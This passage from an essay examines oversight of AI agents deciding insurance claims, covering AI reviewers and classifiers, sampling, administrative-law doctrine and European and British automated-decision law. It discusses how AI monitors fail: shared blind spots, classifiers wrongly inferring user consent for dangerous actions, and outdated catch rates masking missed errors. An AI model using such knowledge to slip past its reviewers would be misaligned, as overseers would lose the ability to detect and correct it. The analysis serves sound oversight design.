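The insurer's figures could even improve. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often a judge is right about good and bad answers. With such estimates, management can work back from the share of claims the system rejects:

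share bad = (share rejected − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If mistakes are independent, the system rejects 1.89% of claims, and the formula correctly estimates that 1% of decisions are bad. Suppose an update turns half the bad decisions into a kind the system always misses. Rejections fall to 1.44%. If management still assumes a 90% catch rate, it will calculate that 0.49% of decisions are bad and conclude that the agents have improved.

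Catalini and colleagues don't measure shared mistakes but assume they are serious, which Kohli's results make plausible. But a reviewing system that misjudges half the bad decisions still stops 4,500 of them a month, far more than ten people could find in a random sample. Management's confidence is false only because it relies on an outdated catch rate, and checking a random sample of approvals would correct that rate. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to AI review that nobody samples than to AI review in general.

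A common reply is that the checker doesn't have to resemble the agent. Ordinary software can compare a payment with the policy limit without interpreting any text. Even a similar model can work from different information. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approving. The insurer could withhold the agents' summary of a claim and show the reviewing system the receipt. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while a separate reviewing system only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

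The checker may not need to be as capable as the agent either. Catalini and colleagues describe "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, as with mathematical proofs. Checking whether a claim was correctly refused doesn't save work in this way, because the checker has to read the same documents as the agent. The evidence on smaller models is mixed. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model at high effort cost about 8% as much as the largest at medium effort, but the results didn't establish which was more accurate. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what users wanted.

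An AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the system it checks, even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on grading tasks, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper can't separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions that the graders followed. If unwritten conventions are the cause, no choice of model will solve the problem, because every system that works from the written standard lacks the same information.

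### An overseer who sets the standard but never applies it

*Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex's review system, describes the system as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's permissions stay the same, and only the party that answers its requests changes. This accurately describes formal authority, since the user still sets the limits, but whoever answers the requests also interprets those limits.

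Users of Claude Code can specify what its classifier should trust, what it should block and which exceptions it should allow. Anthropic writes the rest of the instructions, which do what it calls "the interpretive work", including explaining how to judge whether a user has authorised an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. An overseer can therefore write a sensible standard and still get decisions she would reject.

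Applying a standard also shows where it is incomplete. Cursor's developers changed their categories of risky behaviour as they tested the system, and then had to relabel their test cases. If the system allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the policy or the instructions were too vague. The insurer could run each claim several times to find such gaps, but this would miss cases where the system gives the same wrong answer every time.

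Suppose Alder's standard accepts a bank statement that confirms a purchase. One customer's statement shows the right amount but names a payment company instead of the shop. The agents refuse the claim, and the reviewing system agrees every time, because the standard doesn't mention payment companies. Management would have paid the claim, but it probably won't find out unless the customer complains or someone who knows what management wants decides a similar claim.

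An overseer who sets the standard but never applies it, either herself or through her reviewers, can therefore influence every decision and still fail the test of learning. She doesn't need to apply it often. Alder's managers could decide 200 random claims a month themselves, without seeing either system's verdict, in about 40 hours. That sample would have an 87% chance of including a type of claim that makes up 1% of the total. When the managers disagree with both systems, they can work out whether the systems misapplied the standard or the standard is incomplete.

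The managers should also keep the claims they have decided and run them through the systems again whenever a developer changes a model or its fixed instructions, since such a change can alter how the systems apply a standard that Alder hasn't changed. If the managers later change the standard, they have to decide the affected claims again, or the test will score the systems against the old one.

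## Authority over a rule and authority over each case

Alder's managers write the standard for a million claims a month, though they apply it to only 200 themselves. Setting a standard and applying it are different kinds of authority. A town council has authority over the rule when it sets a speed limit, but a magistrate decides whether a particular driver broke it. Even if the limit is sensible, the wrong driver gets a fine when a camera misreads a number plate.

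American courts treat making a general rule differently from deciding individual cases. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Denver should have given landowners a hearing before charging each of them for paving a street. Each charge depended on facts about the owner's land. In 1915 the Court let Colorado raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing any of the owners. It reasoned that a state can't hear everyone a general rule affects, and that voters have power over the people who make such rules.

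When an AI agent refuses a customer's claim, she may object to the rule it applied, such as one that rejects blurred receipts. The same objection applies to thousands of other claims. She can't vote out the insurer's management, but she can change insurers or go to a regulator. She may instead accept the rule but say that the agent misread her receipt, and somebody has to look at her file to answer that complaint.

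Detailed rules leave less to decide in each case. In *How Much of What Quality?*, Mashaw (1980) discusses American disability benefits, where some judges granted far more claims than others. He describes a grid that sorts claimants by age, education, work experience and the heaviest work they can still do, with a fixed answer for each combination. The grid would make decisions much more consistent, but a claim could depend on whether the claimant was 44 or 45. Mashaw isn't very worried about this in borderline cases, where either answer is defensible. He sees a more serious problem if people accept decisions partly because somebody considered their cases individually.

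The Social Security Administration (SSA) adopted a looser grid with exceptions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The agency could settle by rule what jobs exist for people in each category, as long as each claimant could present evidence about her own abilities. An insurer can divide its work the same way. Management can decide once whether a bank statement may replace a receipt, but a person or system must still decide in each claim whether the customer's statement shows the purchase.

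### Whether the person in charge must hear the evidence

An AI agent makes that second judgment for the 994,000 claims that no reviewer opens. Courts in the United States and England have taken opposite views of government decisions that the person in charge never considered. Neither doctrine binds a private insurer, but both concern the situation it is in.

In the American case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that firms could charge for selling livestock at a stockyard. The firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence, and had only consulted employees of his department. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they were entitled to have this allegation examined, because the law required a hearing and "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and sift the evidence, but the official who made the decision had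 to consider it. If the insurer's management decides the claims, it fails this test for every claim that nobody reads.

The requirement proved hard to enforce. By the time the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, the Secretary had looked at parts of a record of more than 10,000 pages, read the firms' brief and talked to his staff. The Court accepted this and said that judges shouldn't probe his mental processes. It still declared the order void because the firms had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case, which it counted among "the rudimentary requirements of fair play". In 1941, in the same dispute, the Court said that the firms should never have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he reached his decision.

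American officials have to consider the evidence, but the people affected can rarely find out whether the officials did. An insurer could find out more without asking reviewers about their thoughts, because software can record which files a reviewer opened and for how long.

The English case *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943) concerned a factory that the government requisitioned during the war. The power to requisition it belonged to a minister, but a civil servant had made the decision. Lord Greene, the senior judge, rejected the company's objection because ministers have too many duties to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is legally the minister's own. A case note, *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, quotes his view that courts could check only whether the government had acted within its powers and in good faith. English courts now examine such decisions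 more closely.

*Carltona* settles whose decision it was, but not who controlled it. The minister may never have heard of the factory. Lord Greene's reasoning also relies on facts about ministries that are only partly true of AI agents.

| Reason to treat the decision as the minister's own | Whether it holds for the insurer's agents |
|---|---|
| The minister can't decide everything in person | Yes, though the insurer chose to handle a million claims this way |
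| The official works under the minister's authority | Partly, because management writes the instructions but a developer trains the model |
| The minister is responsible for choosing an official competent to decide | Only if management measures how well the agents decide |
| The minister answers to Parliament | Management answers to courts and regulators, but only for errors that come to light |

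Lord Greene could also assume that a person had considered the factory. In 2018 an Australian appeals court heard a case about a letter that a tax official had produced with a computer template. The letter seemed to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a man's debt, but no one had decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision, because a decision requires a mental process, so the tax office could still pursue the interest. A court that applied this reasoning to AI agents might refuse to treat their output as a minister's decision, and might let a government escape promises that those agents had made.

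Businesses are less able to deny responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. It makes sense to hold the insurer responsible for its agents' decisions in the same way, so that the customer has somebody to sue, but this doesn't mean that anybody at the insurer considered her claim.

### Fairness across all claims

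Agencies that pay benefits faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1973 Mashaw wrote a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) suggests that managing a caseload well might be "the management side" of due process, the right to a fair procedure. Mashaw developed the idea in a 1974 article, *The Management Side of Due Process*. On this view, an agency owes claimants hearings and also a system that measures and reduces its errors.

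*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) recounts Mashaw's argument that sampling costs less than reading every file and reveals patterns that distinguish isolated errors from systematic ones. Mashaw also argued that an agency has less incentive to fix the causes of errors if it corrects every error individually, so sampling could improve the system more than full review. Birch is a counterexample to this second argument because it samples files but corrects only the ones its reviewers open.

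Due process doctrine gives Mashaw some support. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the claimant's interest, the government's interest and the risk of error under the existing procedure. Ho and his co-authors interpret this as protecting the accuracy of the whole system, which reviewers can measure from a sample but not from a single appeal. By the early 2000s, the SSA had found that its judges' decisions kept coming back on appeal for largely the same reasons, and that these returns hadn't changed the judges' behaviour much.

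It is harder to say how much an agency should spend on accuracy. Mashaw calculated in 1980 that a disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average and cost less than $500 to decide. Making the process 1 percentage point more accurate would therefore save $300 a claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on each decision. He then explained that this is too simple, because wrongly refusing a benefit doesn't make the public as a whole poorer, and the harm depends on who goes without it. Refusing someone who is plainly unable to work does far more harm than a mistake in a borderline case. An insurer that relies on a single error rate ignores this difference.

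Whoever runs the quality control can also use it to pursue the wrong goal. In 1984 a federal court criticised an SSA review programme for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", and suggested that the agency was using it to get fewer claims approved. An insurer gains from refusing claims, so its managers would face the same temptation.

Even supporters of quality control don't propose it as a full substitute for individual hearings. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that it can "partially replace" the safeguards that automation makes ineffective. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, want courts to monitor their own errors, but also want judges to draw out the facts of each case when a party has no lawyer. Their example is a 2011 Supreme Court case about a father who was jailed for not paying child support. The Court didn't require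 the state to give him a lawyer, but did require other safeguards, such as asking whether he could afford to pay. A low error rate across all such cases wouldn't have shown whether he could.

### Quality review at the veterans' board

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears disputes over benefits, mostly for disability. About 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year. From 1998, the board randomly selected about 5% of these cases for quality review. Staff lawyers read each selected draft before it went out. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it.

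Because the selection was random, researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases fairly. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts reversed the board. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) concludes that the board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames used to run the board's quality review office.

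The Board of Veterans' Appeals had told Congress for over a decade that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Its reviewers judged those decisions by a very lenient standard. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had called error-free, nearly three-quarters of the cases came back to the board.

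That last figure doesn't disprove the board's claim by itself. If veterans appealed 5% of the error-free decisions and three-quarters of those appealed came back, the appeals would reveal faults in fewer than 4% of the error-free decisions. The lenient standard and the lack of any improvement in the cases that reviewers read are stronger evidence against the claim. The board used one programme both to find errors and to produce a score for Congress, so stricter reviewers would have found more errors but also lowered the score.

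The comparison could have missed a benefit that reached every case, such as judges taking more care because any draft might be picked for review. But reviewers could directly correct the drafts they read, and those fared no better, so it would be surprising if review had improved the 95% they didn't read.

Random selection allowed outsiders to discover the failure, so the study is a warning about how an institution uses a sample, not evidence that random samples mislead. Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that agencies should disclose enough for the public to verify such programmes. An insurer, for example, could let a regulator reread some of its sampled files and compare the error rate the regulator finds with the one the insurer reports.

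### What European and British law require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over individual decisions. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must give the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

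A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person formally approves it. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In 2023 the Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at who had real authority. A claims handler who confirms an agent's refusal after 4.3 seconds would probably not make it a human decision.

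It is less clear whether an insurer can rely on the contract exception. European data protection authorities accept that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, but they interpret "necessary" narrowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change that would let a company use this exception even if a person could have made the decision.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The company must tell the customer about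 the decision and let her respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes, and the medical records in a health claim are sensitive data.

The British rules cover significant decisions that have "no meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* interprets this as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. On that reading, even the 6,000 sampled claims count as automated decisions if reviewers open them only after the decisions take effect. Companies disagree about what counts as meaningful involvement, and a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) found evidence of inconsistent implementation. The ICO (2026) published draft guidance in March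 2026 and took comments on it until 29 May.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses more on the system than on individual decisions. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities on essential benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't include the handling of insurance claims, so the Act's high-risk rules could cover a European veterans' board but not the insurer's claims agents. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

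None of these provisions mentions sampling, so the table is an interpretation.

| Law | Random sampling | Escalation | Right of appeal to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not enough, because unread decisions stay fully automated | Enough only for cases that a person really decides beforehand | Required under the contract and consent exceptions, but not enough without an exception |
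| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not enough, for the same reason | Enough only for cases that a person really decides beforehand | Largely enough if the company also explains the decision and uses no sensitive data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Useful for monitoring, but too late to stop a decision | Closer, if people can also override and halt the system | Not enough, because oversight has to happen during use |

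An insurer that reviews only a random sample of its AI agents' decisions could know their error rate precisely and still break data protection law on almost every significant refusal. If it reviewed only the decisions that customers appealed, it might comply with the British rules without knowing how often its agents are wrong.

### What the insurer owes a customer nobody sampled

Birch's reviewers reversed 120 refusals over blurred receipts in April and left 19,880 in place. These customers all had the same chance of selection, which is a fair way to choose files to read but doesn't justify paying some people and refusing others with the same evidence. Once a sample reveals a fault, the insurer owes a correction to every affected customer it can find. Paying all refused customers a share of a total estimated by Medicare-style extrapolation wouldn't correct the individual decisions.

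Some mistakes don't follow a pattern across files. If an insurer's AI agent misreads a customer's receipt because of something peculiar to that photograph, finding faults in other files won't lead anyone to the error in hers, and she may be the only person who knows about it. The insurer owes her at least a reason specific enough to dispute and, if she asks, a person who will read the original documents and has the power to pay her. If a refusal could cause permanent harm, she needs both before it takes effect.

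Appeals on these terms are affordable. In the earlier example, agents refused 100,000 claims, 5,000 of them wrongly, and a two-minute procedure drew 11,500 complaints. Reviewing them all carefully would take about 19 reviewers and cost $92,000 a month, compared with $8 million for reading every claim. Nearly doubling the current staff is a real expense, but it is far less than the insurer saves by not employing a thousand claims handlers.

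However, 3,000 of the 5,000 wrongly refused customers never complained, and some may have known their rights. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) reports interviews with 28 American welfare recipients whom an agency had penalised for breaking work rules. Nearly all believed the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal. Those who didn't appeal saw the hearings as part of the same inflexible agency. An insurer's customers might expect as little from an appeal if the reply reads like the agent's first letter. It would help if the reviewer worked for an outside body or at least spoke to the customers.

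Sampling can show how many wronged customers don't appeal. In this example, reviewers who read 1,000 random refusals that nobody appealed should expect to find about 34 bad ones. Management could then search for similar refusals and reopen them without waiting for complaints. A customer who doesn't complain, and whose file has a mistake unlike any other, would still go unpaid. The insurer can make such cases rarer by improving its agents or making appeals easier, but it can't promise her that a person has judged her claim.
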